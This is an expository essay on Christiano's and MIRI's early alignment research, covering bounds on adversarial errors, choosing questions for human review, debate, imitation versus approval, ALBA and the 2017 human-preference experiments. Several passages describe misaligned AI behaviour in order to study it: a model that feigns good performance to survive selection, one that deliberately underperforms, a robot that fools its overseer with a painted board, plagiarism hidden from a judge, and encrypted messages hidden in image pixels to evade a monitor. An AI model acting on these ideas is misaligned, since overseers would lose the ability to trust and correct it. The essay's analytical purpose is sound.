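Christiano argued for this approach in *Handling adversarial errors*, written by 11 February 2016, when he last edited the copy on the AI Alignment Forum. Nobody can say when a learner will err, and he saw three ways to respond. Researchers could give up supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, try to understand it well enough to control its errors, or build systems that tolerate a small number of errors of any kind. Supervised learning worked too well to give up, and he wasn't sure that the theorems for controlling its errors were true. He thought tolerance was by far the least demanding option.

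One of his own recent proposals failed this test. Suppose someone wants to know whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd, but can check by hand only whether a single number is prime. The proposal trains a system as follows:

1. Ask the question about the whole range, and then about each half, 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000.
2. Reward the original answer if it is consistent with the other two.
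3. Pick one of the halves at random and grade the answer about it in the same way, by splitting it again.
4. After about 13 splits a single number remains. Check by hand whether the system was right about it.

If the system never errs, a proof by induction shows that it must answer every question correctly. But suppose it treats 1 as prime and makes no other mistake. When asked whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even, it answers "even", although there are 1,007. It is also wrong about 1 to 4,000, 1 to 2,000 and every smaller range that starts at 1, so its answers are consistent at every step. Only the hand check of the number 1 can expose the mistake, and a random series of splits ends there about one time in 8,000. The system will therefore give about 8,000 wrong answers, on average, before it receives a correction, while Christiano thought that one wrong answer should have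 been enough.

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano defended the assumption that errors come at the worst moments, even though most errors have no purpose. He argued that the assumption had exposed a real flaw in the prime-counting scheme. The scheme trains the system along random paths through a tree of questions, and everything important may happen in a very small part of that tree. A proof that allows for worst-case errors would also rule out similar flaws that nobody had thought of.

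He also thought that some errors might really be adversarial, though he warned that this part was "very weird". One of his two examples is a model with a "survival instinct". Training searches through many models and keeps those that perform well. A model may perform well because it does what its designers intended, in which case it will keep doing so in similar settings. But it may also have aims of its own and recognize that performing well is the best way to survive. Christiano compared this to aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles. Humans who worked out what was going on might give a wrong answer on purpose if it helped them escape. The two kinds of model can behave the same way throughout training and then differently once the selection stops.

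In the other example, a Bayesian predictor has hypotheses about where its data come from. One is that the world is as it appears. Another is that the data come from a computer simulation whose operators will at some point change the rules. These hypotheses make the same predictions in almost every case, so almost no evidence can distinguish them, and if they start out about equally likely, they stay that way. If the simulators have goals, they can also choose the few cases in which the simulation hypothesis makes false predictions.

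Christiano did not know whether anything so outlandish could happen. In both examples, though, misbehavior weakens the hypothesis or model responsible for it. If the simulation does not end when predicted, the predictor shifts belief away from that hypothesis. If a model deliberately underperforms while selection continues, the honest model gains on it. This can happen only a limited number of times if the intended hypothesis had a reasonable share of belief at the start.

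### Ten bits of influence

This is the bound on logarithmic loss that comes with a grain of truth, and it follows from a short calculation. A Bayesian mixture gives each hypothesis $i$ a prior weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $w$ be the weight of the good hypothesis, and let $P_g(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ be the probability that the good hypothesis gives to a whole sequence of answers. The mixture's own probability for the sequence is the weighted sum over all hypotheses. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the total is at least as large as the good hypothesis's term:

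$$M(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(x_1,\dots,x_T) \;\ge\; w\,P_g(x_1,\dots,x_T).$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its answers, each given the ones before, so the losses in bits add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of the whole. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

$$\text{loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{loss of the good hypothesis} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

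If the good hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis does. This limit holds no matter who chose the questions or what the other hypotheses are like.

After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the good hypothesis's weight by $P_g(x_t)/M(x_t)$, the probability it gave to that answer divided by the probability the mixture gave. The logarithm of that ratio is the mixture's extra loss on the answer, so each bit of extra loss doubles the good hypothesis's weight. Starting from 1/1024, the weight can double only ten times before it reaches 1 and the bad hypotheses have no influence, which accounts for the 10 bits.

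Bad hypotheses can do their damage all at once or gradually. Suppose the good hypothesis has 1/1,024 of the weight and assigns probability 1 to the right answer, while a single bad hypothesis has the rest of the weight and assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer. The mixture gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,024, loses 10 bits at once, and drops the bad hypothesis permanently. If there are instead 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, and half of the remaining ones are wrong each time, the mixture loses 1 bit on each of ten occasions. This is the halving argument with probabilities in place of votes.

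The limit applies only where feedback arrives, because the predictor needs the actual answer $x_t$ to change any weights. A bad hypothesis therefore loses no weight when it controls the predictions on unchecked questions. Christiano gave the example of a system that is trained for a month and then deployed without further updates. After that, no limit on its mistakes applies, and it may repeat the same one forever. If a person instead reviews a random 1% of the system's decisions, each "mistake" in the theorem's sense corresponds to an average of 100 bad decisions, of which only the last is corrected. A limit of ten mistakes then allows an average of 1,000 bad decisions.

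An opponent that chooses its moments carefully can do much more with the same influence. Suppose the predictor gives equal weight to the intended hypothesis and to an adversarial simulation, so that the bound is a single bit, and the simulation answers only one question in 100,000 wrongly. A person who checks one of the 100,000 at random each day will take 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years, to find that question, although its first answer would be enough to refute the simulation hypothesis.

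### One human answer a day

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano asks whether the predictor itself could help find such questions sooner. In his setup, a system answers $N$ = 100,000 questions each day by predicting what a particular person would say. The person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one of the predictions is not acceptably good. The task is to choose the person's question each day so that there are as few bad days as possible.

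Christiano assumed that some prediction algorithm, GoodEnough, always makes acceptable predictions. He also assumed that the predictor, which he called Predict, has a total loss at most $R$ = 10 bits more than GoodEnough's on any sequence of data, as a mixture would if it gave GoodEnough a weight of 1/1024. His third assumption was that Predict's answers on a given day are acceptable if its expected loss over that day's questions is less than 1 bit above GoodEnough's. He even assumed that each day's set of questions is i.i.d., so the difficulty doesn't come from a changing world. But a solution had to work when Predict's errors are adversarial.

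Picking the question at random gives a limit of $N \cdot R$, or 1,000,000 bad days. This is easiest to see if GoodEnough outputs the person's true probabilities, so that Predict cannot beat it on average. On a bad day, Predict's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit higher than GoodEnough's, and a randomly chosen question accounts on average for 1/100,000 of that. The total extra loss on the questions the person answers never exceeds 10 bits, so there can be at most 10 × 100,000 bad days on average, or about 2,700 years of them.

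Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000, the smaller of $2^R$ and $N$, because of a case much like the spam rules that each flag a single message. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely models, and each disagrees with all the others on one question of its own. The same questions come up every day, and each human answer tests one model. If the person reaches the good model's question last, that takes 1,023 days, and on each of them Predict gives too little probability to the right answer.

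He also knew how to limit the bad days to about 1,000 if the mixture can be inspected. Suppose Predict keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least a thousandth of them, by weight, are as good as GoodEnough. Each day the system finds the question on which the hypotheses disagree most and asks the person that question. In the simplest version, there are 1,000 hypotheses, each gives definite answers, and one is right. There are then at most 999 bad days, by the same argument that limited the KWIK filter to 99 questions.

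How much this method gains depends on the weight of the good hypothesis:

| Prior weight of the good hypothesis | $R$ in bits | Most bad days, random question | Most bad days, most contested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 100,000 | 2 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 |
| 1/65,536 | 16 | 1,600,000 | 65,536 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 1,048,576 |

The limit for random questions grows in proportion to $R$, while the limit for contested questions doubles with every bit, so random questions have the better guarantee beyond 21 bits. But the limit for contested questions does not depend on $N$, so a system that answers ten million questions a day would have no more bad days than one that answers 100,000. Christiano wrote that he would be very happy with $2^R$, or with any other limit that did not depend on $N$.

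### Why opacity matters

A neural network has no list of hypotheses to consult. It produces a probability for each answer, and the same probability can come from very different states of belief. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 70%. The person may really say yes seven times out of ten, with every reasonable hypothesis giving that same probability. Or hypotheses with 70% of the weight may predict "yes" with certainty while the rest predict "no" with certainty. The network's output is the same in both cases, but one human answer would teach the system nothing in the first and eliminate a large share of the hypotheses in the second.

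Asking about whatever the predictor is most uncertain of therefore fails. If one of the day's questions is to name a random number from 1 to 100, the predictor will be very uncertain and may lose more than 6 bits when the person answers, but GoodEnough would lose just as much. Learning depends on the gap between the two losses, and Christiano saw no clear way to estimate that gap or to find a question where it is large. Even after the person answers, the system has Predict's loss but not GoodEnough's, so it cannot determine whether the question was worth asking.

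His partial idea was to have Predict generate questions that it would itself answer poorly. If it finds one, the person's answer corrects a real error. If it finds none although some exist, that is also a prediction failure, and Predict can learn from it, though perhaps exponentially more slowly, which is why his hoped-for limit contains $2^R$. The scheme fails because "poorly" has to mean worse than GoodEnough, and nobody can measure that without access to the hypotheses.

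Christiano allowed a solution to assume that GoodEnough can foresee which questions Predict will get wrong, that it can make predictions across many days, and that it makes sensible predictions when it learns events out of order, such as predicting today's events given tomorrow's. The system could ask the person artificial questions as well as ones from the day's list, and it could answer each question by having Predict predict its own answer. He ruled out only the assumption that GoodEnough predicts the person perfectly.

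He suggested Solomonoff induction as a precise model. It is an idealized method that mixes all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No real computer could run it. It also cannot in general predict itself, so he preferred a variant with a "reflective oracle", which can reason about worlds that contain predictors like itself. A strategy that worked only for such powerful predictors would still be useful, since it would rule out any impossibility proof that applied to both realistic and ideal predictors.

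### A tree of questions

The version that interested Christiano most has far more questions. Each day there is a prediction problem for every string of up to 100 bits, about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ in all. Suppose a user wants to estimate how many 100-bit primes there are. For each string $s$, the question is how many of those primes begin with $s$. To estimate how many begin with 10, the user might ask the system how many begin with 100 and how many begin with 101. Each of those questions can be split in the same way, using longer strings.

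The system will never use most of these predictions, but a bad one can do damage even if it is never used. Suppose that Predict would give an absurdly large number for the primes that begin with 100100. If it can predict its own answer, it will also predict that a person who consulted it would arrive at an inflated total for 10010. The error can pass up the tree until it spoils the estimate for all 100-bit primes. The prime-counting scheme with 8,000 numbers has the same structure on a small scale.

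At this size, a limit of $N \cdot R$ bad days is meaningless, and so is a search through all the questions for the most contested one. Christiano thought this version of the problem was harder even to state properly. He wrote that if it turned out to be impossible to solve, that would be "a real challenge" to building a capable system out of many small predictions of what a person would say.

### Taylor's scheme for good and bad predictors

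Taylor looked at a simpler case, in which $n$ separate predictors are available. One is good, the others may be arbitrarily malicious, and nobody knows which is the good one. She saw a danger in letting the system search for the question on which they disagree most. A malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about some strange question so that the system would put it to the person. The question itself could be harmful, for instance because reading it could manipulate the person.

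Her refinement was to let questions arrive on their own:

1. Take questions one at a time, and answer each before seeing the next.
2. Compare the predictions of those predictors that have scored well so far. If they roughly agree, give their shared answer.
3. If they differ significantly, ask the person and use the person's answer.
4. Score each predictor by how well it predicted that answer.

On Arbital, Taylor described much the same procedure under the name KWIK learning. A malicious predictor can no longer compose a question. It can still choose which of the questions that arise to disagree on, but a question that comes up in ordinary use is unlikely to be dangerous to ask. Taylor hoped for a proof that the person would have to answer not many more than $n$ questions, up to a constant factor.

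The predictors might also disagree when the system could not wait for a person to answer. Taylor suggested forecasting which questions were likely to come up and asking the contested ones early. The search for these questions had to be weak, meaning that it could not have access to the predictors' internal workings or go through a huge number of candidates. Otherwise the predictors could again influence which question it found.

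Christiano objected that in the systems he had in mind, behavior depends implicitly on the answers to a very large number of questions, as in the tree, and hardly any of those questions would arrive on their own. Taylor replied that a tree should not contain questions that are unsafe to put to a real person, since the system would have to ask them of simulated people anyway. If all the questions are safe, a simple procedure can find the disagreement. It starts at the top of the tree. If the predictors give different answers there, it checks whether they also disagree about what the person would do first, such as which smaller questions to ask. If they agree about that, they must disagree about one of the smaller questions, so the procedure moves to that question and repeats.

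In the primes example, suppose that one predictor counts 1 as a prime and another does not. Their counts differ for 1 to 8,000 and for 1 to 4,000, but match for 4,001 to 8,000. Following the difference down leads to the number 1 after about 13 splits, where a single hand check shows which predictor is right. Choosing paths at random would take about 8,000 attempts. The procedure misses differences that cancel out before they reach the top, but those do not affect the answer.

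Taylor then added that Christiano's original proposal seemed to work fine with 100,000 questions after all, because she had been criticizing it as if the number were far larger. This makes sense because a malicious predictor that chooses one of 100,000 ordinary questions has fewer than 17 bits of control over what the person reads, while one that chooses any string of 100 bits has 100. Christiano also withdrew his objection, saying that the tree made the problem subtler but didn't rule out Taylor's approach. He still wanted a way to create problematic questions before they came up in practice, and her scheme could do this only if the artificial questions closely resembled real ones.

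Their exchange made no progress on the opaque case. Taylor's scheme needs separate predictors whose predictions it can compare, and a single neural network does not provide them.

### Paying a critic to find errors

Christiano's follow-up, *Handling errors with arguments*, tries to direct the person's attention without looking inside the learner. One AI, Alice, proposes an action for a robot, and another, Bob, may challenge it. If Bob stays silent, Alice receives 1 point and Bob receives 0. If he challenges, they argue in front of a human judge, Hugh, and the winner receives 1 point while the loser receives −1. Bob therefore has an incentive to challenge when he expects to win. In effect, he learns which decisions most need a human answer, which Christiano described as a form of active learning.

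Bob may also be unreliable, so the scheme gives him $R$ chances to challenge each proposal, where $R$ is now a limit on his regret in points. Each unfounded challenge loses him a point compared with silence, so he can make only about $R$ of them. But if he lets a bad proposal through, he forgoes a point on each of the $R$ chances and reaches his limit in one decision. Christiano concluded that the robot would take a nearly optimal action every time, while Hugh would have to settle a number of disputes proportional to $R$.

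He explained the trick by picturing Bob as a weighted collection of agents. If $R$ is 20, at least 5% of the collection behaves sensibly, whatever the rest do. Twenty independent samples have about a 64% chance of including a sensible agent, which will object to a bad plan. But Bob must then do 20 times as much work on every decision, and Christiano thought this slowdown was probably unacceptable.

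The result also depends on how fast regret grows. For general learning problems of this kind, it grows like the square root of the number of episodes. With $N$ decisions and $R$ episodes for each, this gives $R = \sqrt{RN}$, so $R = N$, and Hugh would have to take part in every decision. Christiano hoped that the special structure of the problem would allow much lower regret, but he did not prove that it would, and he acknowledged that everything depended on this.

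Christiano added further AIs as watchdogs against malicious arguments, but the scheme still has to assume that Hugh will otherwise reach the right verdict when someone makes a good argument. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a judge is sometimes wrong. In their model, one debater predicts a label for each item and defends it, the other responds, and a judge rules on the transcript. The debaters see only the verdict, never the true label. For every constant $d$ greater than 1, they found learning problems where $d$ mistakes are enough with a perfect judge, but where $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $d \cdot k$. In ordinary online learning, $k$ false labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

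Lechner and colleagues also found cases in which two competing debaters never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. This counts against relying on competition between Alice and Bob to produce the most useful feedback. It does not refute Christiano's theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob can both learn to argue nearly as well as the intended strategies.

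### The problem since 2016

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a strategy for opaque predictors with a limit that doesn't depend on $N$, or a proof that no such strategy exists. The later positive results use explicit hypotheses. For example, Cohen and colleagues' 2021 theorem on imitation concerns a learner that can compare the candidates it weights most heavily. Similarly, the debaters in Lechner and colleagues' work know the full class of possible judges and can track which ones fit the verdicts so far.

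Recent work does show how the 10-bit guarantee can weaken when a network only approximates a mixture. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) considers a learned predictor of this kind and points out that its remaining error need not be spread evenly. For a universal mixture, the relevant limit is of the order of

$$K + \eta\,2^{K},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment and $\eta$ measures the approximation error. The mixture gives that environment a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the first term is the familiar $\log_2(1/w)$. The second is new. An error that is small on average over all the environments in the mixture may fall entirely on the true one, and there it is larger by a factor of $1/w$.

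With $K$ = 10 and an average error of only 0.01 bits, the second term is about 10 bits, as much as the first. The network could then satisfy its training objective almost perfectly and still have twice the regret that Christiano assumed. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* adds that if the predictor also acts, what it finds out after a rare action can amplify the errors in its later predictions. Christiano takes the value of $R$ as given and asks only how to choose the questions, so someone would first have to establish $R$ for a real network.

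## Christiano's act-based agents and the imitation of humans

Christiano's puzzle about bad days concerns a system that answers questions by predicting what a particular person would say. In other posts on his blog, he explains why anyone would build an AI around such predictions and what it should predict. The designs in these posts need a learner that generalizes well and a person who can judge what the learner does. Learning theory offered some help with generalization but very little with the person's ability to judge.

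### Preferences about the next action

On Arbital, Christiano grouped three designs under the name act-based agents. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take. He illustrated "narrow" with chess. A player may have preferences about a move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (keeping the bishop), the game, and what winning would bring, such as respect for a research team or a fulfilling life. An act-based agent serves preferences near the start of that list. Christiano was unsure how far down the list an agent could safely go.

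Christiano expected act-based agents to behave acceptably despite some mistakes about what people want. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user would not approve of being killed. A system that understands its user roughly will also ask what to do and avoid manipulation, so the user can correct the remaining errors. He pictured the right behavior as surrounded by a "massive crater" of good enough behaviors, all of which lead to the same place in the long run.

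He also reported Yudkowsky's objection that a system for predicting people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, use a wrong definition of utility, and kill its users. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, so the question was how hard it is for a machine to recognize that. Ryan Carey raised a different problem in the comments. The crater argument holds for a system that picks among ordinary human actions, but a system that searches for the action with the highest score may find a strange one that nobody foresaw. Christiano's answer doesn't settle this, because such a search favors actions that are overrated, either by the user or in the prediction of the user.

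In these designs, the agent has only as much foresight as its user, a drawback that Christiano considered part of the reason they are robust. The user must therefore be roughly the agent's intellectual peer. Christiano thought this requirement was realistic because a user can take days over a decision that the AI makes in seconds, hand the job to trusted experts, and get help from other act-based agents. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

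### One decision by imitation and by approval

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time and takes about 3 seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, and it can fail in nearly the same way as the person.

An imitation learner trains on records of what the person did. It learns that people stack quickly 95% of the time and topple the pile 5% of the time. The robot cannot stack quickly, so it can only choose how often to stack slowly and how often to topple the pile. If it always topples the pile, it does the same thing as the person 5% of the time. If it always stacks slowly, the two never match. A standard measure of how far the robot's behavior departs from the person's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the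 same verdict:

$$D = \sum_b P_{\text{robot}}(b)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{robot}}(b)}{P_{\text{person}}(b)}.$$

This is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot fails every time, it is $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or 4.3 bits, so by this measure a robot that always fails is the best available imitation of a competent person.

An approval-directed agent trains on ratings. The November 2015 post *Abstract approval-direction* defines its rule as picking the action $a$ that maximizes $V(a)$, the extent to which the operator would consider $a$ a good action "upon reflection". Suppose the person rates a fast stack at 1, a slow one at 0.9 and a collapse at 0. The learner predicts a rating for everything the robot can do, and the robot stacks slowly.

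| | Imitation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| One training example | The scene and what the person did | The scene, an action and the person's rating of it |
| What the learner predicts | How likely the person is to take each action | How the person would rate each action |
| What the robot does | Matches the person's behavior as closely as it can | Takes the action with the highest predicted rating |
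| Result with the blocks | Topples the pile every time | Stacks the blocks slowly |

The ratings have to reflect how bad each outcome is. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a collapse at −1,000 and a detour at 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

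Approval fails in a different way when the robot can fool the person. Suppose it could prop up a painted board that looks like a finished tower from where the person stands. The board might get a rating of 1 and beat the slow stack. An imitator would have no reason to use the board, since no person ever did. Christiano therefore thought approval suited weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and imitation suited very powerful ones, which can match human behavior. Practical systems might have uneven abilities, and so be able to manipulate a user they could not imitate.

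### Meeting halfway

Christiano's proposal for such systems, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, dates from September 2015. It adapts generative adversarial networks, a method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the year before, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from the real thing. Christiano's change was to have the person cooperate. Hugh is the person, Arthur is the AI that learns the task, and Eva is an AI that evaluates them:

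1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva sees both results and guesses which came from whom.
3. Arthur scores when Eva mistakes its result for Hugh's.
4. Hugh must complete the task every time. Within that limit, he tries to make his result look like Arthur's.

In the block-stacking example, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds. Arthur can then match him by stacking slowly, and a collapse would identify Arthur because Hugh's blocks no longer collapse.

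The scheme can teach only what Christiano called the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving, so the scheme cannot teach Arthur to move. Formally, training fails when Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one she attributes to Hugh and one she attributes to Arthur, and neither of them can succeed by any method in the other's group.

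The advantage is that the game doesn't reward Arthur for results in the world. Hugh alone chooses how to achieve them, and he is unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur will lose points. But Eva must be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh must understand her well enough to know what she would attribute to Arthur. Experiments with adversarial networks had also shown that the evaluator and the imitator need to stay roughly equal in skill.

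### Checking a random share of decisions

Involving a person in every decision would take a great deal of human labor. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposed that the system flip a biased coin each time it needs human feedback. The coin comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and then a person reviews the case. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on the prediction. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult the person about ten times, and the person could take an hour to review a decision the machine made in a millisecond.

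*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains what the coin contributes to the theory. An ordinary supervised learner trains on one set of data and works on another, and its guarantee no longer holds if the two differ. Under counterfactual oversight, the training data are a random sample of the system's actual decisions, and each is chosen for labeling only after the system has made it. As long as the learner cannot predict the coin, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases it handles alone. If the tank classifier began to meet American tanks in sunshine, the person would label some of those pictures, and the learner could drop its rule about brightness.

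Christiano thought this was more than most systems needed. He valued it because it showed that a low-overhead and almost perfectly robust solution existed, so spurious correlations and the cost of labels were unlikely to make the approach unworkable. It also makes failures easier to diagnose, because with a good predictor, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would also have made.

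The guarantee concerns averages, so it does not solve the bad-days problem. At ten reviews a day, the person would take about 27 years on average to see an error that appears once in 100,000 decisions. The review may also come long after the system has acted, which is soon enough to correct a recurring error but too late to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano acknowledged that the coin also does nothing to stop a system that tries to cut the person out of the process.

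### ALBA

An agent that can do only what Hugh can approve or demonstrate isn't much of an advance on Hugh. Christiano's answer was bootstrapping, which he set out most explicitly in a 2016 proposal called ALBA. It builds stronger agents from weaker ones that are already aligned:

1. Start with a person, $B_0$.
2. Use $B_0$ as the overseer to train a fast but limited agent, $A_1$.
3. Let many copies of $A_1$ work together for a long time on each question. The group, $B_1$, is slow but more capable than a single copy.
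4. Use $B_1$ as the overseer to train a stronger agent, $A_2$, and continue in the same way.

The argument that this is safe resembles a proof by induction. If $A_1$ is aligned, a group of its copies should be aligned too, and if the group is more capable than the next agent, it should be able to train that agent to be aligned. But each step must be almost perfectly reliable. If each step preserves alignment with 99% probability, the chance that alignment survives fifty steps is only about 61%.

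ALBA assumes its learning guarantees rather than proving them. The learner must have low regret, meaning that it does nearly as well on its training objective as any comparable agent could. It must achieve this even though its overseer, which grows slower at each level, labels only a small share of its decisions. It must also avoid disastrous errors on rare inputs, and Christiano planned to use adversaries that search for such inputs during training. The proposal shows how to use these properties if someone else proves them or finds that learners behave this way in practice.

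Critics doubted that the other steps were ready for proof. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* objects that ALBA rests on plausibility arguments, which are hard to act on. It adds that the scheme aligns learning systems, but the step that makes a group more capable than its members depends on deliberation, such as a person thinking a problem through, which no available model of agents covered. A reply to Christiano, also titled *ALBA*, calls the proposal good in practice but questions whether "aligned" has a meaning apart from an agent's capacity. A reward may match human happiness perfectly in every circumstance people can think of, but a more capable agent can bring about others, where the match may fail. If alignment does depend on capacity, the induction has no fixed property to carry from one step to the next.

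### MIRI's robust human imitation

In MIRI's agenda, imitation became a problem of statistical guarantees. Taylor and colleagues asked for a measurable objective that gives a system a better score the better it imitates a person. Imitation was attractive because a system that does what a trusted human would do, given time to think, should produce a result no worse than if that human had the system's capabilities. Even this needs care, since a system that interprets it too literally might perform brain surgery on the trusted human to find out what they would have done.

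In their formal version, a system $A$ receives a question $x$ in ordinary language and must give the kind of answer $y$ that a particular person would give. It has a large collection $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ of questions that the person has already answered. The problem is to train $A$ with a statistical guarantee that it eventually gives good answers robustly. They knew of no work on which imitation tasks allow such a guarantee.

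The most direct method is adversarial training. A second system, $B$, tries to tell $A$'s answers from the person's, and $A$ trains to fool it. Suppose $B$ can carry out only the tests in some set $\mathcal{D}$. Training has nothing more to teach $A$ once, for every test $d$ in $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\Pr[\,A\text{'s answer passes } d\,] = \Pr[\,\text{the person's answer passes } d\,].$$

This does not imply that the answers agree on any test outside $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose the question is "What is 17 times 24?" and the person answers "It is 408." If $B$ can check grammar but not content, $A$ can answer "It is 512" with no penalty. If $B$ is also trained to check last digits, $A$ has to give an answer ending in 8, but "It is 518" still passes. Training improves $A$'s arithmetic only as far as $B$ can check it, so more training data or a larger $A$ would not help.

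The gap is more serious when the imitator is capable, because it can exploit the gap deliberately instead of just making careless mistakes. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor considered a system that draws pictures in the style of a person. If the distinguisher is less intelligent than the imitator, the imitator could add very inhuman details that are too subtle for the distinguisher to notice. She asked whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so by how much, but nobody had an answer in 2016.

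Taylor and colleagues also considered variational autoencoders, which train a second network to work backward from an answer to the hidden choices that could have produced it. The autoencoders can efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures, which excludes many procedures. For example, if a person privately picks two large prime numbers and reports their product, the forward procedure is one multiplication, but working backward means factoring a large number. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what a person is trying to achieve and then pursues it. It had produced human-level control of autonomous helicopters, but it treats people as if they were optimizing for a reward, when they are often irrational or ill-informed.

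It was also unclear whether imitation could perform as well as other methods. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. Later theorems bound the errors of an imitator that can query the person it imitates, but they assume that the imitator's hypotheses include a good model of that person.

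### Informed oversight

Approval seems to avoid these difficulties, since people can often judge work that neither they nor an imitator could produce. Christiano pointed out in April 2016 that the judge needs more than superior intelligence, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Taylor and colleagues called this problem informed oversight. They distinguished it from the scalable oversight of *Concrete Problems*, where the difficulty is expensive human feedback. Informed oversight can be difficult even when feedback is cheap, because the system is complex and possibly deceptive.

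One of their examples is a system that writes novels for a human judge. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the judge, it could copy an existing novel and change the wording just enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would see the plagiarism at once, but the judge would have to know which book was copied.

Their other example involves a provable difficulty. System $A$ draws pictures of cats, and system $B$ must make sure that $A$ is not sending messages to a third system, $C$. Digital pictures store the brightness of each pixel as a number, and changing its last binary digit has no visible effect. A picture of a million pixels can therefore hold a million hidden bits, enough for a message of about 20,000 words. In a normal picture these digits would be random. If $A$ encrypts its message with $C$'s public key, the digits still look random to anyone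 without the private key, and $B$ cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart, even if it is more intelligent than $A$. $B$ could block this channel by replacing all the last digits with random ones, but only if somebody has thought of it.

Christiano had suggested training the system to produce a report $r$ along with each action $a$. For a novel, the report might list the books it borrows from. The difficulty is giving the system an incentive to report honestly. Suppose an original story earns 6 points, while a plagiarized one earns 9 if nobody notices and 0 if the report names its source. A system trained only on the story's score will learn to plagiarize and leave out the source. Extra points for informative reports would help only if the overseer could recognize an incomplete one, and an overseer who could do that reliably would already have caught the plagiarism. Taylor and colleagues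 also didn't know what form a report should take to expose plagiarism, hidden messages and offenses nobody had considered.

For the earlier problems, it was at least clear what kind of theorem to look for. A KWIK learner sees the correct answers to its questions, but in informed oversight the label is the overseer's verdict, which can be wrong because the system has done something hard to detect. A bound on how often the system displeases the overseer therefore doesn't bound how often it misbehaves. Taylor and colleagues wrote that much work remained before they would know what formal or statistical guarantees to want. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* gives as one reason that an analysis would have to model humans as agents with limited computing power.

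### Learning from human preferences, 2017

The most influential result of Christiano's program was an experiment. He completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to work on alignment at OpenAI, according to Filan (2021), who later interviewed him. That June, Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to know whether people could train an agent on tasks for which nobody had written a reward function. An earlier system, TAMER, had learned from human ratings in 2009. The new work applied the idea to deep neural networks and much harder tasks:

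1. The agent acts, and the program cuts its behavior into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain these choices.
4. The agent learns to earn as much of the predicted reward as it can, while the person goes on comparing clips.

If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model takes the probability that the person prefers the first clip to be

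$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 5 and 3, the predictor assigns an 88% probability to the person choosing the first. If the person chooses the other clip, the predictor's loss is about 3 bits, and its predicted rewards are adjusted.

The team tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the agent. About 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the robotics tasks. Atari needed 5,500 comparisons, and the agents improved substantially on most of the games but often fell short of agents that could see the score. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the ordinary learner trained on the score, because people rewarded progress toward passing other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged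 robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

Two details bear on Christiano's theoretical questions. The researchers trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which these disagreed most, a rough version of asking the most contested question. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies. Continued feedback corrected this kind of error, much as one would expect from Christiano's argument for sampling a system's current decisions.

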